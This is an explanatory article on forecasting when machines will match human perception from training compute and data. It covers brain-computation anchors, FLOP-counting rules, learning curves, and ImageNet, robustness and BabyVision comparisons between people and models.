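# Forecasting human-level machine perception from training compute and data

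## What does it mean to forecast perception from compute or data?

Machine perception is the interpretation of images, video and sound by computers, such as naming the object in a photograph or writing down the words in a recording. To forecast when machines will do this as well as people, forecasters can ask experts or extend the trend of past test scores. They can also estimate how much computation ("compute" for short) or data an ability should take, and then work out when someone will have that much available.

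The idea predates modern machine learning. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer on technology, each forecast when available computers would match the human brain in calculating power. The standard objection is that a fast enough computer still needs the right software, which might be very hard to create. Both men knew this and had further arguments about it. In machine learning, however, training turns compute and data into software that programmers would not know how to write directly, so a forecast that includes the compute and data needed for training already accounts for some of the difficulty of creating the software. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, makes this argument in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, which it produced to inform its own view of when AI will do what people do.

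### The recipe

Forecasts of this kind go through four steps, though their authors do not always spell them out.

1. Choose a perceptual milestone: a stated level of performance on a stated perceptual test, usually the human level. "Seeing as well as a person" is too vague to count. "Naming the object in a photograph, from a fixed list of 1,000 categories, with 5% error" will do.
2. Choose an anchor, a known quantity from which to estimate what a machine will need.
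3. Convert the anchor into a requirement for a machine, in units of computation or of data.
4. Find when somebody will meet the requirement, which means projecting budgets, chips and datasets forward.

Forecasts of machine perception use three kinds of anchor. The first is the computation of a brain. Open Philanthropy's study concluded that 10¹⁵ operations per second are more likely than not enough to match everything the human brain does. The second is the sensory data of a childhood. A child who is awake for twelve hours a day has had about 22,000 hours of sight by age five, and a forecaster can ask what a machine would learn from that much video. The third is the learning curve of existing systems, which plots their error against the amount of training data. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos, 2019) extended such a curve and concluded that image classifiers would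 need 81 times their current data to reach 5% error.

Open Philanthropy's study compares using an anchor to estimating how many bricks a bridge needs by counting those in a brick bridge nearby. That many bricks is enough, but a more efficient design might need far fewer. If the nearby bridge is made of steel, the builder must also decide how many bricks are equivalent to a steel beam. Converting neurons into computer operations poses roughly the same problem. A learning curve needs no such conversion, since it already describes machines. But it describes particular machines, trained in a particular way on particular data, and a better design can put the next system on another curve.

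### Training compute and inference compute

The unit of computation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Estimates in this field often differ by orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

Most current perception systems are neural networks, which are long chains of multiplications and additions. The numbers they multiply by are called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters a little at a time, over millions of examples, until the outputs improve. Training compute is the total used in this process, while inference compute is what the finished system uses to process one input or run for one second. ResNet-152, a well-known image classifier, takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label an image and took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion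 times more. The brain estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is a running rate, so it is comparable to inference compute. To convert it into a training estimate, a forecaster has to multiply it by a length of time, such as the number of seconds in a childhood, and justify that choice.

Training a neural network takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each piece of input. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from the research organisation Epoch AI, derives this rule by counting operations. Running the network forward uses each parameter once per input, in a multiplication followed by an addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Training adds a backward pass, which traces the error back through the network. At each layer, the backward pass computes the correction to that layer's parameters and the error signal for the layer before. Each of these takes about as many operations as the forward pass,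 so the backward pass adds 4 FLOP, bringing the total to 6.

What counts as a piece of input depends on the design. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, introduced the vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and handles them the way a language model handles words. Almost all the parameters act on every patch. Hence:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × patches per image × images shown

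An invented model with 10 million parameters illustrates the rule. Its images measure 160 by 160 pixels and its patches 16 by 16, so each image yields 10 × 10 = 100 patches. The model goes through a training set of 1 million images 20 times, so it processes 20 million images in total. Training compute is then 6 × 10⁷ × 100 × (2 × 10⁷) = 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. A V100, a data-centre chip with a peak of about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, would need 50 minutes at 40% of its peak, the share that Epoch AI suggests for networks other than large language models. Labelling a single image with the trained model takes only the forward pass, which uses 2 × 10⁷ × 100 = 2 × 10⁹ FLOP.

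The rule works well on real models. For one vision transformer with 307 million parameters, 196 patches per image and 2.1 billion images shown, it gives 766 exaFLOP (an exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ FLOP), while Dosovitskiy and colleagues reported 783. The 2% difference is about what one would expect from attention, the operation that compares every patch with every other, because the parameter count does not capture the compute used for those comparisons.

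Anyone who states a FLOP requirement for human-level vision has assumed a patch size, whether or not they mention it, and that assumption deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also trained a model of essentially the same size with patches twice as wide, so that each image yielded 49 patches instead of 196. It took a quarter of the compute, 196 exaFLOP, and scored 84.4% on ImageNet (the standard test of photographs in 1,000 categories), compared with 86.3% for the model with smaller patches. *Navigating Scaling Laws* (2023) shows that the number of patches grows with the inverse square of patch width, and the compute for attention with the inverse fourth power. *Scaling Laws in Patchification* (2025) reduced patches to a single pixel, which gives 50,176 per image, or 256 times the usual 196, and found that accuracy kept improving all the way down. With that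 many patches, by Epoch AI's formulas for each layer, attention in a standard transformer of the base size would take about eleven times as much compute as everything else together.

Convolutional networks, an older design that includes ResNet-152, slide small filters across the image and reuse each parameter at many positions. Estimating their compute requires counting connections, because counting each parameter once would give far too low a figure. Hestness and colleagues measured about 1,111 FLOP per parameter per training image for such networks, which happens to be close to the vision transformer's 6 × 196 = 1,176.

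Counting conventions also introduce error. Some authors count a multiplication plus an addition as one operation and others as two, which changes a figure by a factor of two. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation of its database, gives 90% intervals of a factor of 3 either way for the most confident entries and a factor of 31 either way for the speculative ones.

### Data, labels and tests

Unique data means training examples counted once each, regardless of repeats. An epoch is one full pass through the training set. The rule for compute counts every image shown, including repeats, so compute can increase while unique data stays the same. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained the 307-million-parameter model on 303 million images for 7 epochs, and then again for 14. Compute doubled and ImageNet accuracy rose from 86.3% to 87.1%, with no additional unique data.

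In supervised learning, every example comes with the right answer, such as the name of the object. Self-supervised learning uses no human labels and creates the training task from the data itself. In 2020, Dosovitskiy and colleagues corrupted half the patches of each image and trained a model to predict the average colour of those patches. After a final round of training with labels, the model reached 79.9% accuracy on ImageNet, 2 points better than a model without the preliminary stage and 4 points worse than one whose preliminary stage used labels. Self-supervised methods have improved a lot since then. The difference between supervised and self-supervised learning matters when comparing models with children, who see a great deal but hear the names of only some of it.

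A self-supervised model learns without category labels, so testing it on categories takes an extra step. Fine-tuning continues training the whole network on labelled examples from the test's categories. With a linear probe, the tester freezes the network and trains one simple classifying layer on top, so the score reflects what the network had already learned. Few-shot evaluation limits the labelled examples to a handful per category, but only in this last step, after long training on other images. *Scaling Vision Transformers* (Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2021) reported 84.86% on ImageNet with 10 labelled images per category, compared with 90.45% for its best result.

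A probe's accuracy depends on where it is attached to a network, as well as on the network itself. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) ran nearly 90,000 probes on 15 vision models. Probes are usually attached to the network's final output. Attaching them at the best point inside the network instead raised accuracy by up to 10 percentage points, without any change to the networks. The gains were largest on images far from the training data, such as quick sketches.

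### Two curves, and where they cross the target

A few points of accuracy may sound harmless. For a forecast they are anything but, because of the shape of learning curves.

Hestness and colleagues divide the curve into three regions. With very little data a model does no better than guessing. Then comes a long stretch of predictable improvement. Finally the curve flattens at an error floor, the error that remains however much data one adds, for instance because some of the test's own labels are wrong. Forecasters work in the middle stretch, and they describe it with one of two formulas, where m is the number of training examples:

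- a power law, error = a × m⁻ᵇ, in which every tenfold increase in data multiplies the error by the same fraction;
- a straight line in the logarithm of data, error = c − d × log₁₀(m), in which every tenfold increase subtracts the same number of points.

*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), from Hestness's group, found power laws in image classification, speech recognition, translation and language modelling. Researchers have to measure the exponents because theory does not predict them. *A Probabilistic Method to Predict Classifier Accuracy on Larger Datasets* (2023) cites a 2017 finding that accuracy on image tasks rises with the logarithm of the amount of data.

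Under a power law with slope b, cutting the error by a factor of k takes k^(1/b) times as much data. Because b is in the denominator of the exponent, the data needed rises steeply as b gets smaller. With the value that Hestness and colleagues use for images, 0.309, halving the error takes about 9 times as much data. With their value for word-level language models, 0.066, it takes about 36,000 times as much.

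An invented example shows how bad this gets even when the measurements barely differ. Suppose a model has an error rate of 40% after training on 1 million images and 30% after 10 million, and the target is 5%. Now suppose the second measurement had been 28% instead.

| Error at 10 million images | Slope b of the power law | Images needed, power law | Images needed, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
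| 30% | 0.125 | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 3.2 × 10⁹ |
| 28% | 0.155 | 6.8 × 10¹¹ | 8.3 × 10⁸ |

An error of two percentage points in one measurement changes the power-law answer by a factor of 25. The choice of formula changes it by a factor of about 5,000 in the first row, even though both curves pass exactly through the same two measurements. A third measurement would help less than one might hope. At 100 million images, the straight line predicts 20% error and the power law 22.5%, a gap much smaller than the 10 points that Odonnat and colleagues could gain by moving the probe.

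Neither formula can hold forever. The straight line in the first row reaches zero error at 10 billion images and goes negative after that. The power law is more sensible because it never reaches zero, but as written it has no error floor. If there is a floor and it is above the target, no amount of data will be enough to reach the target.

### Why perception

Despite this uncertainty, the method is worth applying to perception, mostly because other abilities suit it less well. Many perceptual tests come with measured human scores, so the milestone can be stated as a number, whereas there is no agreed error rate for a task like running a company. Machine results on the same few tests also go back many years, often with the training compute reported. Dosovitskiy and colleagues alone list 18 models with the training compute of each and its accuracy on six tests.

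Networks trained on vision tasks are among the best predictors of activity in the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes signals from the eyes, which gives some basis for comparing machine vision with biological vision. Estimates of how much computation biological vision involves are still rough. Moravec estimated that the retina, the thin layer of tissue at the back of the eye, performs 10⁹ calculations per second, assuming that it detects edges and motion. Open Philanthropy's study used newer network models of retinal cells and estimated 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, with high uncertainty. The visual cortex also takes part in prediction, learning and the control of movement, so a forecast whose milestone is an image-classification score covers only part of what people do when they see.

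## What counts as human-level perception, and have machines reached it?

The best-known human score in machine vision, 5.1% error on ImageNet, comes from one person who labelled 1,500 photographs with five guesses at each. A machine first beat that score in February 2015, but using a different person, scoring rule or set of pictures moves the date back to 2013 or forward to 2022. On one test of simple visual puzzles, the best machine was still well behind six-year-olds in January 2026.

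### One annotator and 1,500 photographs

The annual ImageNet competition ranked image classifiers by top-5 error, the share of images for which the right label was not among the system's first five guesses. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) measured human performance on the same test for comparison. Each person saw a photograph beside a list of the 1,000 categories, with 13 example photographs for every category, and picked five categories. Untrained people found this extremely hard, mostly because they overlooked categories that they did not know were on the list, so the researchers relied on two annotators who practised first. Annotator A1 practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500, which took about 25 hours at roughly a minute per image. Annotator A2 practised on 100 and labelled 258.

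A1 had an error of 5.1% and A2 had 12.0%. GoogLeNet, which won the 2014 competition, had 6.8% on A1's images and 5.8% on A2's, so it did worse than one person and much better than the other. Russakovsky and colleagues concluded that people need a lot of training to be competitive on this test, and A1's score became the human benchmark.

A1 made 76 mistakes on 1,500 images, an error rate of 5.1%. The 95% interval is about 4% to 6%, but it accounts only for chance in which photographs A1 was given. Two people are too few to show how much error rates vary between people, although these two people's rates differed by more than a factor of two.

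He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, then reported a top-5 error of 4.94%, to their knowledge the first result to surpass human-level performance on the challenge. Microsoft, their employer, announced that the system was the first to surpass people at classifying the challenge's objects. The margin over A1 was 0.16 percentage points, or about two photographs in 1,500. The human figure is based on few people, which is easy to overlook. The public version of the labelling page, which the researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote, credits A1's 5.1% to "our best annotators", in the plural.

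With A2 as the benchmark, machines would have reached human level in 2013, when the winning entry's error fell to 11.7% from 16.4% the year before. A stricter benchmark than A1 counts an image as correct if either annotator got it right. Of the 204 images that both labelled, only 5 fail this test, an error of 2.4%, compared with 4.9% for GoogLeNet on the same images. The choice of benchmark greatly affects a forecast. Under a power law with a slope of 0.3, for example, reducing error from A2's 12.0% to A1's 5.1% takes 17 times as much data, and reducing it from 12.0% to 2.4% takes more than 200 times as much.

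How much of the 5.1% reflects failures of sight is also debatable. Of A1's 76 mistakes, 28 were confusions between similar species or breeds (the categories include more than 120 kinds of dog), and 18 came from not realising that the right category was on the list. Russakovsky and colleagues expected expertise and practice to shrink both groups. GoogLeNet's mistakes look more like failures of sight. It missed small or thin objects, such as a quill in someone's hand, in about 22 images. Another 13 of its mistakes were on photographs with colour or contrast filters, and about 6 were on sketches, toys, statues and other abstract versions of an object. None of A1's mistakes came from an object being small, thin or abstract.

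### Five labellers and a 400-page guide

Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, spent a year on a more careful comparison, starting with how answers are scored. Top-5 error, which allows five guesses, can be too lenient. ImageNet has five kinds of turtle, for example, so anyone who recognises a turtle can name all five and be right. Top-1 error, which allows one guess, is too harsh because many photographs show several of the listed objects and only one of them counts. Shankar and colleagues therefore reviewed every label that 72 models had proposed for 40,683 images and recorded which ones were correct. They then measured multi-label accuracy, which counts a single guess as right if it matches any of the correct labels. For the median model, multi-label accuracy was 8.9 points higher than top-1 accuracy and 7.4 points lower than top-5 accuracy.

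Then five people trained for the test. They practised on images outside the test set, wrote a 400-page guide to the distinctions between categories, and got help from a dog-show judge with 20 years' experience. While labelling, they could consult 100 example photographs per category, compared with 13 for A1. Each labelled 2,000 images, which took a median of 36 hours. Half of the images came from ImageNet and half from ImageNetV2, a newer test set whose makers followed the original collection procedure as closely as they could.

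| Multi-label accuracy | ImageNet, all categories | ImageNetV2, all categories | ImageNet, objects only | ImageNetV2, objects only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best labeller | 97.3% | 96.7% | 99.1% | 99.8% |
| Weakest labeller | 91.9% | 91.1% | 97.0% | 96.7% |
| Best model (2020) | 95.5% | 89.6% | 95.0% | 89.1% |

On the full set of categories, the best model was more accurate than two of the five human labellers and less accurate than the other three. It trailed the best labeller by a small but statistically significant margin (p = 0.037). All five labellers were 3 to 9 percentage points more accurate than the models of early 2015, when claims of superhuman accuracy began. On this evidence, those claims were about five years premature.

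The columns for objects leave out the 410 animal categories. On objects, even the weakest labeller beat the best model. All five people mislabelled the same ten images, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 models mislabelled another 27, of which 19 showed objects, such as a cup or a nail.

The change in scores on ImageNetV2 is perhaps more informative for a forecast based on data. The people's scores changed by less than a point between the two test sets, while every model's fell by at least 5 points. The best model lost 5.9 points even though it was trained on a billion Instagram photographs, nearly a thousand times as many images as the standard training set contains.

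All five people tested had co-written the paper, so they had good reason to try hard. Three of them had reviewed the test images during the earlier labelling, and those three then avoided the data for six months to forget what they had seen. The other two had never seen the images, yet both beat the best model on ImageNet, one of them by only 0.2 points, or two photographs. Shankar and colleagues suspect that people could do better with longer training. "Human level" here means the accuracy of a motivated expert with reference material, and most people would score far lower.

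Models have since caught up on the full set of categories. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) reports that the best models had reached multi-label accuracies above 97% by 2022. This is about level with the best human labeller, although the models were scored on a larger set of images than the 1,000 from ImageNet that people labelled. Reviewers then examined the remaining apparent mistakes. Nearly half were valid labels missing from the list of accepted labels, but 40% were obviously wrong to a human.

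### Wrong labels and the error floor

Many of the disputed answers result from how ImageNet's makers collected their labels. They showed annotators an image with one proposed label and asked whether the label was valid, as *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) explains. Annotators didn't have to say what else was in the image or whether another label would fit better.

Estimates of how many labels are simply wrong vary widely. Russakovsky and colleagues found 5 in 1,500 images, or 0.3%. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, cite a later estimate of about 6%. Part of the difference is probably because Russakovsky and colleagues based their figure on an inspection of the mistakes made by A1 and GoogLeNet. That inspection would have missed any wrong label that both A1 and GoogLeNet included in their five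 guesses.

Ambiguity affects more images than outright error does. Shankar and colleagues found that 18.2% of ImageNet's validation images have more than one correct label, with 2.3 on average. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) describes a relabelling effort in which at least one model's prediction differed from the official label on 24,889 of the 50,000 validation images. Five human raters then completed each labelling task for those images. In *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024), two people labelled each of 10,000 ImageNetV2 images, and their answers differed enough on 6,425 to need further review.

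A viewer who recognized everything in every photograph, but didn't know ImageNet's labeling conventions and picked at random when several labels fit, would still have a top-1 error of roughly 10% to 16%. On the 18.2% of images with several correct labels, this viewer would pick the official one about once in 2.3 tries, which adds about 10 percentage points of error. If another 6% of labels are plainly wrong, the total could reach 16%.

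The best models have already reached this level. EVA-02, a vision model that the 2024 relabelling project used, has a top-1 accuracy of 90.05%, and the best model of Zhai and colleagues had already passed 90% in 2021. A model can match or beat the imaginary viewer if it has learned to recognise objects and has also learned ImageNet's labelling habits, such as which item on a cluttered desk usually gets the label. *Are we done with ImageNet?* provides some evidence that models have learned these habits. It found that recent classifiers' gains over older ones were substantially smaller on its new labels than on the original labels.

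A top-1 error of 5% on the original labels is therefore a strange target, and a learning-curve projection to "5% error" means little unless its author says how error is measured. The lowest achievable error is much lower with multi-label scoring. One labeller was right on 99.8% of the ImageNetV2 objects, so wrong and ambiguous labels can explain only a small part of the best model's 11% error there.

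### Altered images

ImageNet's test photographs closely resemble its training photographs, which favours systems trained on them. Geirhos and colleagues instead measured out-of-distribution accuracy, meaning accuracy on images altered in ways the training images were not. They built 17 sets of such images. Five contain sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, photographs redone in the style of a painting, and images that combine one object's shape with another's texture. The other twelve contain photographs with changes such as added noise, blur, lower contrast, false colours or rotation.

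Ninety observers took the test in a darkened room and gave 85,120 answers. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that cut short further processing in the brain. The observer then clicked on one of 16 everyday categories, such as dog, chair or aeroplane, so observers didn't need to tell dog breeds apart. Geirhos and colleagues ran 52 models on the same images and converted each model's ImageNet categories into the same 16.

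People averaged 72.3%. Two models did better:

- Noisy Student, a convolutional network that had learned from 300 million images, scored 82.9%.
- A large vision transformer that had learned from 14 million images scored 73.3%.

CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images with text from the web, came close with 70.8%. ResNet-50, a standard network trained only on ImageNet's training set, scored 55.9%, and AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012, scored 43.4%. The biggest gains in robustness came from larger training sets rather than newer designs, which supports forecasting from data. But this is in tension with the ImageNetV2 result, where training on a billion photographs did not close the gap.

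Machines were ahead on 12 of the 17 sets, but people were more robust on sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, blurred images and images with conflicting shape and texture. Russakovsky and colleagues predicted a similar split in 2014, expecting machines to overcome filters and rotations fairly easily and abstract depictions less easily.

Geirhos and colleagues showed people each image for only 200 milliseconds so that the brain would have little time to go back over it, because most of their models process an image in a single pass. They acknowledge that people might score higher with a longer look. In 2021, therefore, machines passed the level people reach when they see an image only briefly.

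Equal accuracy also leaves room for quite different mistakes. Two viewers who are each right 95% of the time, and whose mistakes have nothing to do with each other, will both be right or both be wrong on 90.5% of images. To correct for this, Geirhos and colleagues used a measure called error consistency:

error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Error consistency is 0 when two viewers agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they are right and wrong on exactly the same images. CLIP's error consistency with people was 0.28, the highest of any model. Noisy Student, the most accurate model, had 0.17, about the same as the far weaker AlexNet. People agreed with one another much more than that, and so did the standard networks. On sketches, the convolutional networks ResNet-50 and VGG-16 reached 0.74 with each other. Geirhos and colleagues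 suspect that networks with the same training data pick up the same shortcuts. The low agreement with people hardly matters to someone who only wants correct answers, but models were still some way from failing where people expect them to.

### Puzzles for young children

The leading vision systems of 2025 and 2026 are multimodal models, which take in pictures and text and answer in text. They do very well on tests that require both visual perception and academic knowledge. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores 92.8% on MMMU, a set of 11,500 college-level questions with images. Such scores are only partly evidence of perception, because *BabyVision* also cites an earlier finding that models could reach 42.9% on MMMU without seeing the images.

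*BabyVision* aims to test visual perception without relying on education. Its 388 questions cover 22 kinds of task in four groups: spotting fine differences, following lines and paths, understanding space, and continuing patterns. Chen and colleagues drew the tasks from textbooks for children under 12 and from standard tests of visual development. They discarded images that required much reading or cultural knowledge, and kept a question only if two experts agreed on the answer and the reasoning. They ran the models at their highest reasoning setting.

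Adults scored 94.1%. The best of the models, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, and in a pilot study it came out about 20% behind six-year-olds. The scores for single tasks, published in January 2026, show how uneven the models are:

| Task | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 | Claude 4.5 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting clusters | 88.9% | 66.7% | 44.4% | 24.1% |
| Counting identical patterns | 92.7% | 61.4% | 25.7% | 6.7% |
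| Finding the one that differs | 87.5% | 56.3% | 9.4% | 0.0% |
| Finding two that match | 80.0% | 14.7% | 8.8% | 5.9% |
| Following tangled lines | 89.5% | 13.2% | 31.6% | 8.8% |

Models did worst at following lines and at spatial tasks. They often lost track of a line where it crossed another, and they had trouble picturing a solid object from a different side.

The scores for individual tasks are imprecise. The benchmark has 388 questions across 22 tasks, or about 18 per task, so one question can move a task's score by 5 or 6 points. The models may also struggle partly because they have to answer in words, whereas a person can solve a maze by tracing the path with a finger. Chen and colleagues made a second version, *BabyVision-Gen*, in which image and video generators answer by drawing on the picture. They report promising gains in following lines and spotting differences, but say the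 generators remain unreliable.

The scores will also soon be out of date. Gemini 3 Pro Preview beat the runner-up by about 15 points, so one model raised the top score by that much. Still, a deficit of 44 points is far too large to be explained by small samples or awkward answer formats. People also outperform leading models on BLINK, an older test of basic vision. They score 95.7%, and Chen and colleagues describe the gap as substantial. *BabyVision* uses only still images, so it does not test the tracking of moving objects, which infants can do within their first months.

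### The milestones and their dates

"Disputed" in the table means that a machine has matched the number but the comparison is open to serious objection. The 5.1% figure is disputed because it comes from a single annotator and because of the later result of Shankar and colleagues. The 97.3% figure is disputed because people and machines worked on different selections of images.

| Milestone | Human score | Best machine score and date | Status |
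|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet top-5 error, annotator A2 | 12.0% | 11.7% (2013) | Passed |
| ImageNet top-5 error, annotator A1 | 5.1% | 4.94% (February 2015) | Disputed |
| ImageNet multi-label accuracy, best of five labellers | 97.3% | above 97% (2022) | Disputed |
| ImageNetV2 multi-label accuracy, objects only, best of five labellers | 99.8% | 89.1% (2020) | Not reached as of 2020 |
| Average over 17 sets of altered images, seen for 200 milliseconds | 72.3% | 82.9% (2021) | Passed |
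| *BabyVision*, adults | 94.1% | 49.7% (January 2026) | Not reached as of January 2026 |

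## Do machines see as well as animals when both use the same computation?

In the most direct comparison so far, a small neural network sorted pictures more accurately than honeybees did, using about a thousandth of the computation that the analysis attributed to the bees' brains. That ratio is very uncertain because the estimate for the bees comes from counting synapses (the connections between nerve cells) and guessing how much arithmetic each one is equivalent to. Under plausible guesses, the bees used anywhere from about 17 to about 90,000 times as much computation as the network. Comparisons with the human brain are even less certain. Similar reasoning, applied to the human retina, has given estimates for the whole brain from 10¹² to 10²⁰ operations per second.

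These comparisons all concern inference compute and leave out what a brain or a network spends on learning.

### Moravec's retina

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) began his argument with the retina because neuroscientists understood it unusually well and robots were already doing similar work.

1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. Each one reports on a single patch of the image and signals an edge or a movement there. The retina handles about ten images per second, so it makes about ten million detections per second.
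2. Robot vision programs need about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement in comparable video. Matching the retina therefore takes 10⁷ × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second) in the unit of the day.
3. The human brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Matching the brain therefore takes about 10¹⁴ instructions per second.
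4. Humanlike machines will make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000. Computers doubled in capacity every 18 months in the 1980s and seemed to be doubling every 12 months by the late 1990s. At that rate, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁴ instructions per second in the 2020s.

An instruction is not quite the same as a FLOP, but the difference hardly matters at this level of precision.

The second step is the strongest, because Moravec could draw on decades of robot vision. By his account, 1 MIPS was enough to track a white line, 100 MIPS to follow a road, and 10,000 MIPS to find three-dimensional objects in clutter. He had less evidence for the third step. He put the number of neurons at 100 million in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, a ratio of 1,000, so scaling by neurons would have given 10¹². He scaled by volume instead, which amounts to assuming that an average neuron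 in the brain does 100 times as much computing as one in the retina.

Moravec defended scaling by volume on the grounds that retinal neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that he scaled by neuron count in the 1980s and got 10¹³, then switched to volume for a later book and got 10¹⁴.

Moravec also checked his brain estimate against chess. Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, processed moves at a speed equivalent to 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the estimate for the whole brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But the check could hardly have failed, because nobody had measured that fraction, and one part in 300 would have sounded about as plausible if the brain estimate had been ten times higher.

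Moravec's forecast date barely changed when he raised his target. In the 1980s he expected a $10,000 computer to perform 10¹³ operations per second by about 2020 or 2030. His later target was 10¹⁴ from a $1,000 computer, which is a hundred times as much computing per dollar, but he still expected it by about 2030 because computing costs had started falling faster. His hardware forecast was doing well in 2020, when a V100 chip delivered about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and cost about $10,000. That left most of the decade for the price to fall tenfold.

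### Imitating the retina's signals

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020), the full version of the Open Philanthropy study, calls this kind of argument the functional method. The method is to choose a part of the brain whose job machines can already approximate, find how much computation the machines use, and scale that amount up to the whole brain.

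Moravec's description of the retina is incomplete. Neuroscientists have found that the retina also anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when an expected flash fails to arrive, adapts to changes in lighting, and suppresses vision while the eyes jump. Carlsmith therefore looked at two neural networks that predict the electrical signals of ganglion cells, the cells whose fibres form the optic nerve.

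One network has three layers and predicts the responses of salamander cells to natural scenes. Its predictions correlate with the real signals at more than 0.7, compared with 0.8 for the retina's own reliability. It needs about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP to predict one cell for one second, but most of that computation happens in early layers that many cells could share. Carlsmith divided it among 2,500 cells, which gives about 10⁷ FLOP/s per cell and 10¹³ for a retina with a million of them. The other network is based on primate cells and needs about 10⁸ FLOP/s per cell, or 10¹⁴ for the retina.

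The compute estimate depends heavily on how many cells share the network. A typical experiment records 5 to 15 cells. If the salamander network were divided among so few, it would require about 2 × 10⁹ FLOP/s per cell, and the retina would need 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Carlsmith says he has no clear idea of the right number of cells.

He then scaled each retina estimate up to the whole brain in several ways:

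| Scaled by | Brain relative to retina | From Moravec's 10⁹ | From the salamander network's 10¹³ | From the primate network's 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass or volume | 4 × 10³ to 10⁵ | 4 × 10¹² to 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ | 4 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ |
| Neurons | 10³ to 10⁴ | 10¹² to 10¹³ | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ |
| Synapses | 10⁵ to 10⁶ | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ |
| Energy use | 4 × 10³ | 4 × 10¹² | 4 × 10¹⁶ | 4 × 10¹⁷ |

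Even the ratio of volumes is uncertain by a factor of 25, because published estimates of the retina's size differ by that much.

The higher columns probably overstate what seeing requires, because predicting every signal in the optic nerve is harder than just finding edges and movement. Carlsmith also points to EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier designed to use little compute, which takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to name the object in ten photographs per second. That is a thousandth of the lower modern figure for the retina alone, even though the classifier presumably has to detect edges too. He treats the retina networks as only weak evidence that the brain needs more than 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

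Scaling up from the retina could still give too low an estimate, because the rest of the brain has denser connections, more feedback loops and probably a much greater capacity to change with experience. Even so, several retina specialists Carlsmith consulted were fairly sympathetic to this approach.

### Matching a classifier to the visual cortex

The visual cortex is closer to what people usually mean by seeing, and image classifiers are a machine counterpart to it. EfficientNet-B2 reaches about 95% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, close to the 94.9% of human annotator A1, and uses about 10⁹ FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images per second, so Carlsmith calculated that the network would need about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to match that rate. He estimated that the visual cortex has 1 to 10 billion neurons, or roughly 1% to 10% of the brain's total.

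Two more numbers are necessary, and both are guesses. One is the share of the visual cortex's work that goes into classifying images, which Carlsmith put at 0.3% to 10%. The other is how much more compute a network would need to classify images as well as people really do. The calculation is then:

whole brain = network's FLOP/s × human-level factor ÷ (share of cortex's work × cortex's share of brain)

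If the human-level factor is between 10 and 1,000, the estimate ranges from 10¹⁰ × 10 ÷ (0.1 × 0.1) = 10¹³ FLOP/s to 10¹⁰ × 1,000 ÷ (0.003 × 0.01) ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The two guesses account for a factor of about 3,300 in this range, and the uncertain neuron count for only a factor of 10.

There are good reasons for a human-level factor above 1, though none of them shows whether it should be 10 or 1,000. Classifiers that do well on ImageNet lost 40 to 45 percentage points of accuracy on ObjectNet, a set of everyday objects photographed under more varied conditions, although a later model recovered much of that. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, while people can probably recognise more than 10,000, some as specific as one particular mug. A typical classifier receives about 150,000 numbers per image, while the optic nerve has a million fibres.

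The share of the cortex's work is harder to estimate. A mouse's movements and its estimate of where it is in a maze both affect activity in V1, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. In one study of 307 neurons in monkey V1, the image shown explained more than 15% of the variation in activity for only about half the neurons. In those neurons it explained 28% on average, and the best network captured about half of that. So even in the neurons that respond most clearly to pictures, the network predicts only about a seventh of the variation in activity.

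A deeper objection is that the effort a brain puts into a task may have little to do with the compute the task requires. Carlsmith gives the example of multiplying two 32-bit numbers, which takes many nerve signals to do in your head but only one FLOP on a computer. He gives the functional method less weight than estimates from counting synapses, which give a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He takes the visual cortex figures as weak evidence that this range is not much too low.

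### One network against one patch of cortex

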